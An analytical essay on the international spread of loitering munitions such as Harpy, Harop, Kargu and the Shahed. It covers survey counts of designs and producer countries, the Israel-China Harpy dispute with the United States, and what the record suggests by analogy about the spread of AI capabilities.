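# Loitering munition exports and what they show about the spread of AI capabilities

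## What loitering munitions are, and how much of them is AI

A loitering munition is an expendable drone with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area before it strikes. The first ones targeted air-defence radars. Armies now also aim them at vehicles and individual soldiers, and some models fit in a backpack. News reports usually call them "suicide" or "kamikaze" drones.

In 1990 Israel was almost alone in making loitering munitions. The Vertical Flight Society (2023), an engineering association, counts organisations in over 30 countries that have since developed or produced them or their close relatives. Some users bought the weapons, while others copied an existing one, built them under licence, received them from a sponsor state, or assembled them from traded parts. Governments have tried to control each of these routes, with uneven results. People who worry about who will get advanced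 AI face a similar problem, and can compare it with this record of more than thirty years. The value of the comparison depends on how closely the weapons resemble advanced AI, though, and some of them contain no AI at all.

### What counts as a loitering munition

A loitering munition is itself the missile, so its owner loses it in the strike, whereas a reusable armed drone such as the American Reaper fires its missiles and flies home. Owners can afford the loss because many models are cheap. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) puts the price of the Switchblade 300, a small American model for infantry, at probably around $50,000, compared with an estimated $32 million for some versions of the Reaper.

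An ordinary guided missile also destroys itself, but it has very little time to search for a target. Kelsey Atherton's *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* (Brookings, 2021) compares two weapons for destroying air-defence sites. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and covers some 55 miles. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles. A crew can therefore launch Harpy knowing only the radar's general area, but needs a better idea of its location to fire HARM.

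Loitering munitions are harder to distinguish from other expendable drones. A one-way attack drone is any drone its user expects to lose in the strike. Loitering munitions are one kind, as Drone Wars' *Small drones, big problem* points out, and drones that fly straight to fixed coordinates are another. Many writers ignore the difference. The Vertical Flight Society treats the two terms as synonyms, and a 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, counts the Shahed-136, Iran's best-known attack drone, among loitering munitions. Hinz (2026), in *Networking the Shahed*, considers this a mistake. For Hinz, a loitering munition has a camera, a video link and a control link, so that an operator can pursue a moving target. The traditional one-way attack drone has none of these and flies to a preprogrammed location.

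Hinz is right about the Shahed, but read strictly, his test would exclude Harpy, the weapon that began the category. Harpy homes on radar signals and had no datalink until an upgrade in the early 2000s. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, as Atherton reports it, defines loitering munitions as weapons that find and engage targets with no human able to intervene. That definition includes Harpy but excludes every model whose operator approves the strike. The ability to wait is a better test because Harpy and the camera-guided models have it and the basic Shahed does not, though under this test an upgrade can change a weapon's classification.

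The distinction between one-way attack drones and cruise missiles is even weaker. NATO's glossary counts any self-propelled munition whose course is controlled in flight as a missile, and *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones*, a primer from the newsletter Missile Matters, notes that long-range one-way attack drones clearly meet that definition. This seems about right for the basic Shahed, which does a cruise missile's job slowly and for much less money.

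### A weapon meant to do without an operator

The idea of a flying bomb with no pilot goes back to the First World War, but the loitering munition is more recent. *One way attack* (Gettinger, 2023) traces it to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force's jet-powered reconnaissance drones were expensive to run and the Pentagon looked to hobbyists' model aircraft for something cheaper. In early 1973 its research agency, DARPA, began a project called AXILLARY, in which small drones carrying explosives would circle over an area until an enemy radar began searching for aircraft, then dive into the radar. American forces had reason to want such a weapon, since they had lost more than 200 aircraft to surface-to-air missiles in Vietnam, according to Atherton, and crews there had flown missions to bait missile batteries so that other aircraft could attack them.

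The AXILLARY drones were meant to fly without an operator to save money. "We don't want a man in the loop," Brigadier General Lovic Hodnette, then the Air Force's director of reconnaissance and electronic warfare, told Congress in March 1975. Using operators and recovering the aircraft would have added manpower and logistics costs. AXILLARY and the programmes that followed it never produced a working weapon, because budgets shrank and the design grew more complicated. Gettinger thinks they probably contributed to Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed in the late 1980s and which became the first commercially successful loitering munition.

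The Air Force later changed its view of weapons without a human operator. *Loitering Munitions* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2017) describes LOCAAS, a small autonomous munition that DARPA and the Air Force worked on in the 1990s to attack mobile missile launchers. The programme ended in the early 2000s after the Air Force judged the lack of human oversight too great a risk. The targets may explain part of the difference, because a working radar emits a signal that few other objects produce, while a missile launcher on a road has to be told apart from a lorry.

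### Harpy, Kargu and the Shahed

Harpy can select and attack a target using only the target's radar signal. Its operators choose an area and launch the drone, which flies there and circles. Its receiver compares the radar signals it picks up with preset frequencies. If one matches, the drone homes in on the source, and if the radar switches off, it can return to circling. The operators decide that any enemy radar in a certain area and period is a target, and the drone selects which one to attack. IAI's *HARPY*, a brochure from October 2025, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any army has used it in that mode.

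Harpy does not need machine learning to carry out this procedure. Bode and Watts adopt a broad definition of autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Machine learning is one way to build such a machine, in which software improves at a task by finding patterns in data instead of following a rule that an engineer wrote. Harpy is autonomous in this broad sense, and it follows a written rule. It could still be called AI, since the term has meant many things, but it has little in common with the systems people have in mind today.

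IAI's next well-known model, Harop, which the company first showed in 2009, gives the human more to do. It carries a camera, and an operator uses the video to pick the target, start the attack and call it off if necessary. Harop is the newer and more sophisticated weapon, so a weapon's date of manufacture is a poor guide to how autonomous it is.

The Kargu, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, comes closer to what "AI weapon" suggests. An operator on the ground can supervise it through its camera. STM has advertised the Kargu-2 as using real-time image processing and machine learning against fixed and moving targets. Advertising is weak evidence of what a weapon does in the field, and the best-known report of the Kargu-2's autonomous use, in Libya in 2020, is still disputed. Recognising objects in an image is also much harder than matching a radio frequency. According to Bode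 and Watts, most existing target-recognition software works reliably only on large, distinct objects such as tanks and radar sites.

The basic Shahed-136 has far less autonomy than either. *Shahed-131 & -136 UAVs*, a visual guide from the Open Source Munitions Portal, explains that nobody can pilot the drone remotely. It uses satellite navigation to fly itself to coordinates entered before launch, which is a kind of autonomy, but it neither searches for a target nor chooses one.

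| Weapon | Can it wait over an area? | Who or what picks the target | Machine learning in targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Yes | Radar receiver, within limits set by the crew | None reported |
| Harop | Yes | Operator, from live video | None reported |
| Kargu-2 | Yes | Operator, with image recognition | Advertised by the maker |
| Basic Shahed-136 | No | Planner, before launch | None |

These four are fairly representative of what countries had sold and copied up to 2023. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found references to AI for only two, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. Their survey relied on public material, so it could have missed secret features, but manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to advertise any AI their products have.

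The proportion has probably risen since. *UAVs* (2026), a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, draws on Ukrainian intelligence descriptions of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition with AI, and of an upgraded Iranian Shahed-136 with a camera and AI. Ukraine examines the wreckage, but it also has an interest in how people see its enemy's weapons. Even if one fully accepts its descriptions, most of the export record concerns drones without any machine learning aboard.

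### Five layers that travel separately

A loitering munition depends on an airframe and engine, a way of navigating, a sensor, targeting software, and people who know how to use it. A new user can acquire these in different ways and at different times.

The Shahed shows that the layers can be changed separately. Russia first bought the drones from Iran, then set up its own production with Iranian help and changed the navigation layer several times while keeping the basic aircraft. IISS records that a Russian anti-jamming antenna replaced the Iranian one, and that more capable Chinese antennas followed. Russia added cameras and radio links later still. Trench Art's *Some Of Russia's Shahed Attack Drones Have Pilots Now* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Russian pilots were steering some Shaheds in flight. Ukrainian jamming and the drones' predictable routes had given Russia a reason to do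 this. A Shahed with a camera and a pilot can go after targets of opportunity, so it falls somewhere between the two categories that Hinz separates.

In 2026, US forces used a drone called LUCAS against Iran. The Washington Times (2026) described it as reverse-engineered from an Iranian design, though the origin of these triangular-winged drones is disputed. The newspaper could not establish what part AI played in decisions to strike, and a drone's software cannot be inferred from its shape.

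Target-recognition software costs almost nothing to copy, but it depends on training data. Bode and Watts stress that accurate military data is hard to get and that such systems may work reliably only in conditions like those they trained on. A copy that performs well in one country's terrain could do badly in another's. Visual navigation, in which a drone compares its camera's view with stored images, has spread more easily. Cruise missiles have used versions of it for decades, and IISS credits better hardware and software with bringing it to small, cheap drones.

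Skill is the part of a loitering munition capability that outsiders notice least. Ukrainian officials who run long-range drone strikes told IISS that the missions need complex planning and that relatively few of the drones reach their targets. On the front line, each side can counter the other's jamming within days, so drones soon stop working if the unit that receives them can't adapt them.

### Spread, and the ability to use what has spread

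*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to new holders by any route, including independent invention. *Proliferation* is diffusion that some government or body is trying to prevent. South Korea's purchase of Harpy from Israel, a willing seller, was diffusion. Russia's production of Shaheds is also proliferation, because it uses components that Western governments are trying to deny Russia. The distinction depends on the politics of a transfer, so the same drone can be an example of both.

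Neither word implies that the new holder can do much with the technology. That takes *adoption capacity*, meaning the money, skills and organisation to turn a technology into a usable capability. Money alone is not enough. Gettinger and Holland Michel recount that Britain spent an estimated $300 million between the early 2000s and 2013 on Fire Shadow, which was supposed to improve on Harpy, then dropped it because the technology was not mature enough. IISS attributes the rapid takeover of the Russian-Ukrainian front line by small drones partly to both states' high capacity to buy, build and deploy them, and partly to the supply of cheap parts on the world market. Adoption capacity can also grow quickly under pressure. Only about a tenth of the companies now making drones in Ukraine had worked in that or a related field before 2022.

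*Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools and software so that it can carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing errors. Its user may hold the weights or have only *hosted access*, which means using the model over a network while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

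Because so few of the exported weapons contained machine learning, their history can serve mostly as an analogy for the spread of AI rather than a record of it. The comparison has to be made one obstacle at a time. When the first holders of a capability, or their governments, try to keep it from others, which obstacles slow the others down, and do the same obstacles exist for a file of model weights or an agent? A seller's control over spare parts, for instance, matters for AI only if a model needs something comparable after delivery.

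## How far the weapons have spread, and how that is counted

By May 2023, companies and state arsenals in 32 countries had publicly shown more than 210 types of one-way attack drone. A survey six years earlier had found about 35 types in eight countries. Both surveys mainly counted designs, though people often quote their figures to show how far loitering munitions have spread. A country can unveil a design, produce one in quantity, own some, or use them in war, and many countries have done only one or two of these.

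### Unveiling, producing, owning and using

Azerbaijan used loitering munitions long before it designed any. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Israel first delivered Harop loitering munitions there around 2015. Azerbaijan reportedly used them in border fighting in 2016 and then widely in its 2020 war with Armenia. Its own companies first showed designs in 2022, so a 2021 list of countries that design these weapons would have left out one of the world's most experienced users.

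Spain had five loitering munition designs by May 2023, one more than Russia, but Russia uses its few types on a large scale. European Security & Defence, a trade magazine, reports that the tracking website lostarmour.info had confirmed more than 3,500 strikes by the Russian Lancet as of early August 2025.

Stockpiles and use can also differ a lot. US Special Operations Command acquired 1,000 Switchblade 300s between 2012 and 2020 and launched up to 400 of them in Afghanistan. In May 2025 Poland signed a framework agreement for 10,000 Warmates, a small Polish loitering munition, with deliveries until 2035. The manufacturer, WB Group, called this the largest single order for loitering munitions in the world. A count of designs includes the Warmate once, the same as a prototype that nobody has bought.

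An unveiling can be weak evidence that a country has developed its own drone. IISS finds Saudi Arabia's defence sector so opaque that it is hard to judge the progress of most of its drone projects, and notes that foreign-made drones sometimes appear there as Saudi designs.

### The two surveys

Gettinger and Holland Michel compiled the 2017 survey at Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone. They listed the loitering munitions they could find in public sources, mostly manufacturers' pages and the trade press, and gave each one's maker, size, range and year of introduction. They warned that some had no buyers yet and that others belonged to programmes that had apparently ended.

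*Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (Gettinger, 2023) uses much the same method but also includes drones that fly straight to fixed coordinates, such as the Shahed-136, and goes back to 1972. About 87 percent of the types seemed to be in development or use, and the rest were historical.

Part of the jump from 35 types to more than 210 therefore comes from a change of definition. The database gives a year for nearly every entry, which allows a comparison under a single definition. It lists 58 types by the end of 2017 and 216 by May 2023, a bit less than a fourfold rise, compared with the sixfold rise in the headline figures. The number of producer countries rose from 13 to 32. Even these figures probably overstate the growth somewhat, because a drone from 2021 leaves more traces online than a prototype from 1991. But they support Gettinger's observation that more than half of the producer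 countries had entered since the Bard survey.

Gettinger also reported that the United States and Israel accounted for nearly two-thirds of the types before 2018, but only 12 percent of the new ones in the five years after. Nearly two-thirds looks a little high, since the database has 34 American and Israeli types out of 58, or 59 percent. The 12 percent is right (16 of 136).

The two pioneers unveiled 14 types in 2013–17 and 16 in 2018–22, while all other countries together went from 12 types to 120. The pioneers' share fell because so many other countries joined them, not because they slowed down. A count of designs does not measure whose weapons work better.

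### A tally of first designs

The database also shows how the number of countries designing loitering munitions grew. The table gives a running total, counting each country from the year it first unveiled a type.

| Period | Countries unveiling their first type | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1999 | United States (1972), Germany (1977), Israel (1986), France and South Africa (1991), Iran (1999) | 6 |
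| 2000–2007 | None | 6 |
| 2008–2016 | United Kingdom (2008), China (2011), South Korea (2012), Poland (2014), Australia and Turkey (2016) | 12 |
| 2017–2019 | Taiwan (2017), Armenia, Slovakia and Ukraine (2018), Canada, Estonia, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (2019) | 21 |
| 2020–May 2023 | India and Saudi Arabia (2020), Belarus, Serbia and Spain (2021), Azerbaijan, Indonesia, Lithuania and Pakistan (2022), Brazil and Sudan (2023) | 32 |

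The count of countries grew by about one every six years from 1972 to 2007, two every three years from 2008 to 2016, and more than three a year from 2018 to 2022. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, which flattens once most of the likely adopters have adopted. The curve for loitering munitions had not flattened by May 2023, but it had not got steeper since 2019 either.

The tally can only go up, so a country that gave up on these weapons decades ago still counts. Six of the 32 countries are included because of a single entry, and Canada's is the DroneBullet, which is made to hit other drones. The years are also uncertain. The database lists Harpy as appearing in 1986, Gettinger and Holland Michel put its introduction in 1990, and European Security & Defence gives 1991 as the likely year it first entered service.

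Assigning weapons to countries is another problem. The database lists Germany and Israel as separate entrants, yet IISS traces Harpy to a German anti-radar drone that IAI eventually produced. It leaves out armed groups, and lists the Samad-2 and Samad-3 under Iran although the Houthis in Yemen have managed to produce drones of this family locally. It also leaves out countries that only buy loitering munitions, however many they have.

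### Who owns Harpy and Harop

SIPRI's database of arms transfers is the standard public source on who owns loitering munitions. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* classes them as missiles, so they are exempt from the 150 kg minimum that applies to other drones. Harpy, which weighs slightly less than that, would otherwise be excluded. The database covers sales, gifts and manufacturing licences, but leaves out most components, transfers of technology, and deliveries that either government did not authorise.

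SIPRI's *Trade in and licensed production of major conventional weapons*, a register for 1995–2005, lists Harpy's early sales. A later SIPRI register, from October 2020, covers Harop. Seven civil-society groups attached it to their *Complaint to the UN Human Rights Council Working Group* (2020) about Israeli arms sales to Azerbaijan. The last column of the table gives the year of each buyer's first design, taken from the tally above.

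| Buyer | Weapon | Deliveries | Number delivered | Buyer's first own design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Harpy | 1998–99 | about 50 | 2011 |
| South Korea | Harpy | 1998–2000 | about 100 | 2012 |
| India | Harpy | 1999–2000 | about 40 | 2020 |
| Turkey | Harpy | 2001–04 | about 108 | 2016 |
| Azerbaijan | Harop | 2015–16 | about 50 | 2022 |

Nearly all of these numbers are estimates, which SIPRI puts in brackets. The record is also incomplete. Gettinger and Holland Michel note that IAI claimed in June 2015 to have sold "hundreds" of Harops to different customers. That is hard to reconcile with 50 for Azerbaijan unless there were other large buyers. Israel generally reports its exports of major arms to the UN's arms register, but SIPRI found that it had omitted all of those to Azerbaijan.

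Companies often keep their customers' names secret too. Janes' *IAI secures contracts for loitering munitions worth more than USD100 million* covers three deals for Harop and the smaller Rotem, including one with an Asian navy that IAI did not name. According to Shephard Media's *Israel Aerospace Industries signs two loitering munitions deals*, IAI later sold Rotems to Estonia and three NATO countries, then signed further contracts with undisclosed users.

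Lists of owners disagree. Defence Blog's *Azerbaijan's loitering munition spotted during military exercises* lists three known Harop users: Israel, India and Azerbaijan. Gettinger and Holland Michel found reports of eight foreign buyers, but they treated Harpy and Harop as one family. Their eight include Germany, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, none of which has a Harpy entry in SIPRI's register for 1995–2005. The five buyers in the table are best read as a minimum.

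### Counts since 2023

No later survey seems to have repeated the 2023 count of types and countries. The newer figures measure other things.

The Australian Army Research Centre writes that three countries had armed drones in 2010, more than 40 had them by 2024, and 118 have them today. These counts cover every kind of armed drone, including large reusable ones. The near-tripling in about two years probably comes more from a looser definition of "armed drone" than from purchases. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) describes a dataset of 234 purchases by 34 African countries from 21 supplier countries since 1980. More than half of the 1,959 drones in it date from 2020 or later, but the dataset also covers drones of all types.

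SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, from its 2026 yearbook, concludes that states are producing and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before. Production figures support this. Aevex, an American company, had delivered 5,000 Phoenix Ghost loitering munitions to Ukraine by December 2024, European Security & Defence reports, and the German start-up Helsing has received orders for 10,000 drones for Ukraine. The magazine also classifies first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera on the drone, as improvised loitering munitions. Russia and Ukraine each make these in the low millions a year, so a count that uses this classification has to include millions of weapons that Gettinger's database barely covers.

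### Why the line turns upward

The curve may have this shape because countries could not make these weapons until recently, because they had little reason to want them, or because nobody was willing to sell them.

The case for capacity starts with Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli applied similar reasoning to drones in 2016, and concluded that drone warfare demands so much of a country's industry, organisation and infrastructure that even rich and militarily advanced states had struggled with it. On this view, countries with a strong aerospace industry should be the early entrants, and poorer countries should enter late or never.

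The flat part of the line fits this quite well. The United States, Germany, Israel, France and South Africa all had established arms industries when they joined. Iran, which looks like an exception, had been building drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s. The fit is worse for Italy, Japan and Sweden, which could surely have designed a loitering munition but have no entries in the database.

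Britain tried to build a loitering munition, Fire Shadow, but the programme failed. The drone, by the missile company MBDA, was to weigh about 200 kg, fly for six hours and reach 100 km. In 2014, a year after Britain abandoned it, Poland's WB Group unveiled the first Warmate, which weighs under 6 kg and flies for about an hour. That Poland succeeded before Britain suggests that capacity depends on more than money and engineers. The account by Gettinger and Holland Michel is too brief to show whether Fire Shadow failed mainly because of immature technology, the budget or a fading need.

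The comparison with Poland suggests that the capacity a country needs depends heavily on what it is trying to build, and designs have become much smaller. *The Dawn of the Loitering Munitions Era*, a prize-winning essay by a US Army master sergeant (Nasereddine, 2021), puts the weight of most loitering munitions developed after 2010 at between 2 and 30 kg, compared with 135 kg for the original Harpy. If the capacity required fell, the upward turn could have happened without any sudden improvement in the countries that reached it. This explanation keeps the theory consistent with the upward turn but makes it harder to test, since almost any pattern fits if one can say afterwards that the weapon had become easier to build.

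Comparing recipients of the same sponsor's help gives better evidence that capacity matters. Iran has supplied both Russia and the Houthis. IISS reports that Russia mastered production of the Shahed-136, while the Houthis, with much less industry, could produce only simpler designs locally. Similarly, Nasereddine, drawing on Gilli and Gilli, reports that groups such as Hezbollah and Islamic State got little further on their own than model aircraft and commercial drones packed with explosives.

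Using a finished weapon seems far easier than designing one. Nasereddine calls Azerbaijan's military "a third-rate force" but credits it with breaking Armenia's air defences within 48 hours using drones and loitering munitions from Turkey and Israel. The essay is meant to alarm the US Army, and the early strikes also used reusable armed drones. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that an army can use loitering munitions well even if its country cannot yet design them.

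If demand drives the spread, the newcomers should be countries with dangerous neighbours, and they should join after wars that show what the weapon can do. A 2017 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that security threats, such as territorial disputes, and technical capacity both affect which states acquire drones. The tally includes pairs of rivals such as China and Taiwan, Russia and Ukraine, Armenia and Azerbaijan, and India and Pakistan. All eight countries joined between 2011 and 2022, but their disputes are mostly decades older, so rivalry can help explain which countries joined but not when.

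Wars explain the timing better. The database lists 17 new types in 2019, nine in 2020, 45 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. The jump came right after the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan in the autumn of 2020, and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some of it may not be real, because the pandemic cancelled many arms fairs in 2020, and some of the 2021 designs must have been under way before the war.

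The growth also came mainly from countries already in the tally. Newcomers contributed only five of the 45 types in 2021. The war seems to have led existing designers to design more, with much less effect on how many countries design these weapons. Government money also encouraged more designs. Gettinger attributes most of India's 14 types to requests from its own armed forces, and notes that the Pentagon asked for about $622 million for such drones in its 2024 budget, an 85 percent increase.

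Under the supply explanation, the spread depends on who was willing to sell. If that is right, countries will own the weapon before they can make it, and some will learn from what they bought. The Harpy and Harop record appears at first to fit, because all five buyers in the table went on to unveil designs of their own. IISS also reports that other states widely used Israel's Hero and Orbiter families as templates.

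The Harpy buyers took 13 to 21 years to go from first delivery to their own first design, though, which is a long time if they were learning from the weapon they bought. China, India, South Korea and Turkey also had rivals and growing arms industries, so they might well have designed loitering munitions without buying from Israel. Poland, Australia and Taiwan did so with no recorded purchase of Harpy.

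A tally of first designs can't separate these explanations, because small designs, new sellers and well-publicised wars all arrived within a few years of each other. Separating them would take data on every state, including those that never acquired the weapon. Fuhrmann and Horowitz used this approach to study drones in general. The supply explanation is strongest for countries the tally leaves out. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan reportedly bought Harpy or Harop and had unveiled no design of their own by 2023. If those reports are right, the two countries have the weapon mainly because Israel agreed to sell it.

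## Direct sale and the seller's hold after delivery

A country that buys a finished weapon often needs the seller for years afterwards. Drones age in storage and need spare parts and overhauls. Enemies change their equipment, so the owner wants better sensors and new software. New crews also need training. This continuing need is *after-sale dependence*. Where nobody else can easily meet it, the seller keeps some control over the weapon after delivery.

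An end-use control is a legal condition on who may hold an exported item and what the holder may do with it. It can forbid a particular use from the day of delivery, but a government that breaks it still has a working weapon. If the seller instead withholds parts and support, the buyer can't get them by breaking a promise, but the seller has to wait for the weapon to wear out or become outdated.

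How long that takes depends on the weapon. A radar aircraft flies constantly and soon needs the maker's help, while a loitering munition normally sits in its container until the single flight that destroys it, so its owner can go longer without support. A developer that offers an AI model only by hosted access has a much tighter hold than either kind of arms exporter, because it can end the service at any time.

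Israel's sale of Harpy to China is the best-documented test of a seller's hold over a loitering munition after delivery, although the pressure to use that hold came from the United States.

### The sale, and who knew about it

Israel had sold arms to China in secret since around 1980. Evron (2013), in *Between Beijing and Washington*, puts the total by 2000 at more than sixty deals, worth $1–2 billion on conservative estimates. Israel's arms makers earned over 70 percent of their income abroad. SIBAT, the Defence Ministry unit that issued export licences, also promoted exports, and the Foreign Ministry, which might have warned of diplomatic trouble, had little say.

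The Harpy sale was apparently the last of these deals, and sources disagree on its date. The aviation magazine Flight International gave 1994, while The Forward's *China Crisis Straining U.S.-Israel Ties* gave 1999. According to Shichor's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (2005), Israel and China negotiated in the mid-1990s, and Israel had reportedly sold about 100 drones by 1999 for $55–70 million. A contract in the mid-1990s with deliveries up to 1999 would explain most of the disagreement.

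The number of Harpys China bought is less certain. SIPRI estimates about 50, and an unnamed source told the news agency UPI that Israel had sold "a few tens". South Korea paid $52 million for 100 Harpys, or about $520,000 each, according to Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*. If China bought 100, it paid between $550,000 and $700,000 each, and if it bought 50, it paid more than $1 million each. The larger number fits South Korea's price better, unless China's payment covered a lot besides drones. DIMSE, a campaigners' database of Israeli arms exports, records that the deal also required Israeli staff to train the Chinese operators.

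Part of the quarrel was over whether the US government knew of the sale. Shichor writes that Israel reported the deal and that American officials were upset but did not explicitly object. Alex Fishman, an Israeli journalist quoted by UPI, gave the same account and added that Israeli officials took the mild response as permission. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief under George W. Bush, reportedly told associates that the Pentagon did not know of the sale. Both accounts could be true, since Israel would have reported the deal to the previous administration.

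### How the sale became a crisis

The public learned of the sale in July 2002, when the Washington Times reported that several Harpys had appeared at a Chinese military exercise in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. In a war over Taiwan, China could use them against Taiwanese or American radars. In January 2003, at American request, Israel suspended all negotiations on new arms exports to China.

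The weapons already in China still needed support. Israel had supplied spare parts in 2002, and in 2003 it agreed to renew China's stock and told the US government. Shichor writes that Harpy components probably reached Israel in August 2004. UPI reports that when China asked for seven more kits that year, Amos Yaron, the director general of Israel's Defence Ministry, ordered his staff not to deliver them because he knew the Americans were sensitive about the subject. Israel was therefore holding back some support before the dispute became public.

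That happened in December 2004. American officials had concluded that IAI, Harpy's maker, was going to improve the drones and not just service them. They demanded that Israel stop the work and confiscate the Chinese components. Pentagon officials refused to deal with Yaron, and the head of the US Air Force cancelled a visit. In April 2005 the Pentagon suspended some information-sharing with Israel on the F-35, a fighter the United States was developing with partner countries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* (2005), citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, adds that the suspension also covered high-tech equipment for ground troops, and that US officials asked for details of more than sixty deals with China.

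Israel gave way in stages. It replaced senior defence officials, and its foreign minister publicly apologised in June. The Forward reports that the Americans then asked for a written apology from the defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, and a new export law within 18 months, after which Mofaz called off a trip to Washington in July.

### Maintenance or upgrade

Yaron told a parliamentary committee that the matter concerned "spare parts, nothing beyond that". American sources told Flight International that China had signed a contract for an upgrade in 2003. The improved Harpy would have an electro-optical sensor as well as the radar receiver, and a datalink through which a ground station or manned aircraft could assign targets to drones already in the air. Shichor writes that the new technology may have been able to find a radar even after its crew had switched it off. This would have mattered because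 switching off is the obvious defence against the original Harpy.

The evidence favours the American account of what IAI was planning over Yaron's. An Israeli defence official told UPI that the agreement with China covered both maintenance and upgrading, and that Israel was simply following it. Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005) also quotes Mofaz speaking in March 2005 of learning "the fate of the upgrade".

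Israel had a better argument than Yaron's denial. If the old contract already promised an upgrade, the work was part of a deal that predated Israel's commitments to the United States in 2000 and 2003. American officials saw it as a separate deal that Israel should have reported. The contract's wording would probably settle the question, but the published accounts do not give it.

The two governments also disagreed about whether the upgrade contained American technology. Flight International found no American-made subsystems in Harpy, and an Israeli official told UPI that there was "nothing American" in the drones. But Flight Daily News reported an American claim that the upgrade used technology the United States had shared with Israel. If so, Israel may have broken its understandings on passing imported items to third parties. The United States would then have had a legal claim against the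 upgrade, though still none against the original drones. None of these reports identifies the technology.

### What went back to China

China seems never to have received the upgrade. Whether it got its components back is harder to establish.

In May 2005 Globes reported a compromise in which Israel would not upgrade the drones and the United States would drop its demand for confiscation. Its source was an article by the Power and Interest News Report, which Three Monkeys Online's *Return of the Red Card* reprints. According to a senior Chinese official cited in the article, Israel had returned the drones without upgrading them. DIMSE also reports that they were returned without upgrades.

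A month after the Globes report, however, Haaretz wrote that Israel would keep the components under the planned US-Israeli agreement and expected to pay compensation. In August, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* (2005) reported that Israel was still negotiating the compensation. *Sino-Israeli Security Relations* (Segev, 2018) states that the United States prevented the return of the components.

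The evidence for a return comes largely from one anonymous official, whose government had reason to play down a humiliation. The Haaretz report is evidence of a plan, which Israel may not have carried out. It is safest to assume that anything China got back had not been upgraded. Flight International did report a $100 million Chinese order for "a large number" of Harpys with the datalink, but the other accounts mention no such purchase, and China would hardly have needed the upgrade if it had already received these.

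China had sent only parts, not its whole stock of drones, so the fate of those parts is less important. Shichor, writing during the dispute, thought China still had most if not all of the drones.

### Why Israel gave way

Israel needed American approval to export systems that included American components or know-how. It described Harpy as entirely its own design, so US officials had no legal veto over the original sale and at best a disputed claim over the upgrade. Instead, they put pressure on Israel through the F-35 programme. Harpy did not depend on the F-35, but Israel's air force wanted the aircraft and Israeli companies wanted a share in the programme.

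President Clinton's budget request for 2001 included $2.82 billion in military and economic aid for Israel, according to *Israel Rebuffs U.S. Demand To Cancel China Arms Deal* (Boese, 2000). That aid was about forty times the highest estimate of what China had paid for its Harpys.

The United States and Israel had already argued over the Phalcon, an Israeli airborne radar. In 1996 Israel agreed to fit it to four Russian-made aircraft for China, at about $250 million each. It would have been China's first airborne early-warning system, able to track many aircraft and ships at once from long range, and American officials feared that it would change the military balance around Taiwan. Boese's *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal* (Arms Control Association, 1999) reports that the State Department's spokesman conceded he had no reason to believe the radar contained American-controlled technology,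 so US law could not prohibit the sale.

The chairman of the House subcommittee on foreign aid then threatened to hold back $250 million, the price of one aircraft. The State Department said the sale should not be tied to aid, but the threat gained support in Congress. According to Kumaraswamy's *Israel-China Relations and the Phalcon Controversy*, Israel cancelled the sale in July 2000, hours before a vote on suspending the money. Evron adds that Israel wanted American support in its talks with the Palestinians, then under way at Camp David. Israel later agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation.

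In both disputes Israel said it had told the Americans early and heard no firm objection. For the Phalcon, American officials replied that they had raised concerns repeatedly since 1996. An informal veto is prone to this kind of misunderstanding because, unlike a licensing law, it does not oblige officials to answer yes or no. An ally that expresses disapproval of a deal but does nothing for three years can easily seem to have accepted it.

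The United States intervened before Israel delivered the Phalcon radar, and China never received it. UPI reports that US embassy staff went to the airport to check that the aircraft left Israel without the radar. By the time the United States intervened over Harpy, China had held the drones for about five years, so American pressure could affect only improvements and parts.

The Phalcon sale would also have left Israel with the stronger hold after delivery. The Arms Control Association pointed out in 1999 that China would have had to train new crews and depend on Israel for maintenance. This might have reassured American officials a little, but it did not change their position, perhaps because a seller's hold works only if the seller is willing to use it.

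The United States had more power over Israel than Israel had over China, because Israel had no real substitute for American aid and aircraft, while China could buy from Russia. China had bought less from Israel during the 1990s once cheap Russian weapons became available. Some Israeli officials suspected that American companies were using security as a pretext to block a competitor. Commercial rivalry may explain part of the American pressure in other disputes, but it is a poor explanation for the Harpy dispute, since no American company was going to sell China a replacement.

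### The 2005 agreement and the 2007 law

Mofaz and his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, signed a classified memorandum in August 2005. What it requires is still unclear. "It doesn't create any veto power for the United States," a Pentagon spokesman told the Arms Control Association. Israel's ambassador called its main principle "mutual consultation", in remarks that the United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005) reproduces with the joint statement. Yet Keinon, in *Israel, US sign agreement ending tension over drones to China*, reported a belief that the memorandum gave the United States an effective veto over some sales. Evron, relying on Israeli press reports, goes further and says that Israel needs American approval for any defence or dual-use export to China. (A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses.)

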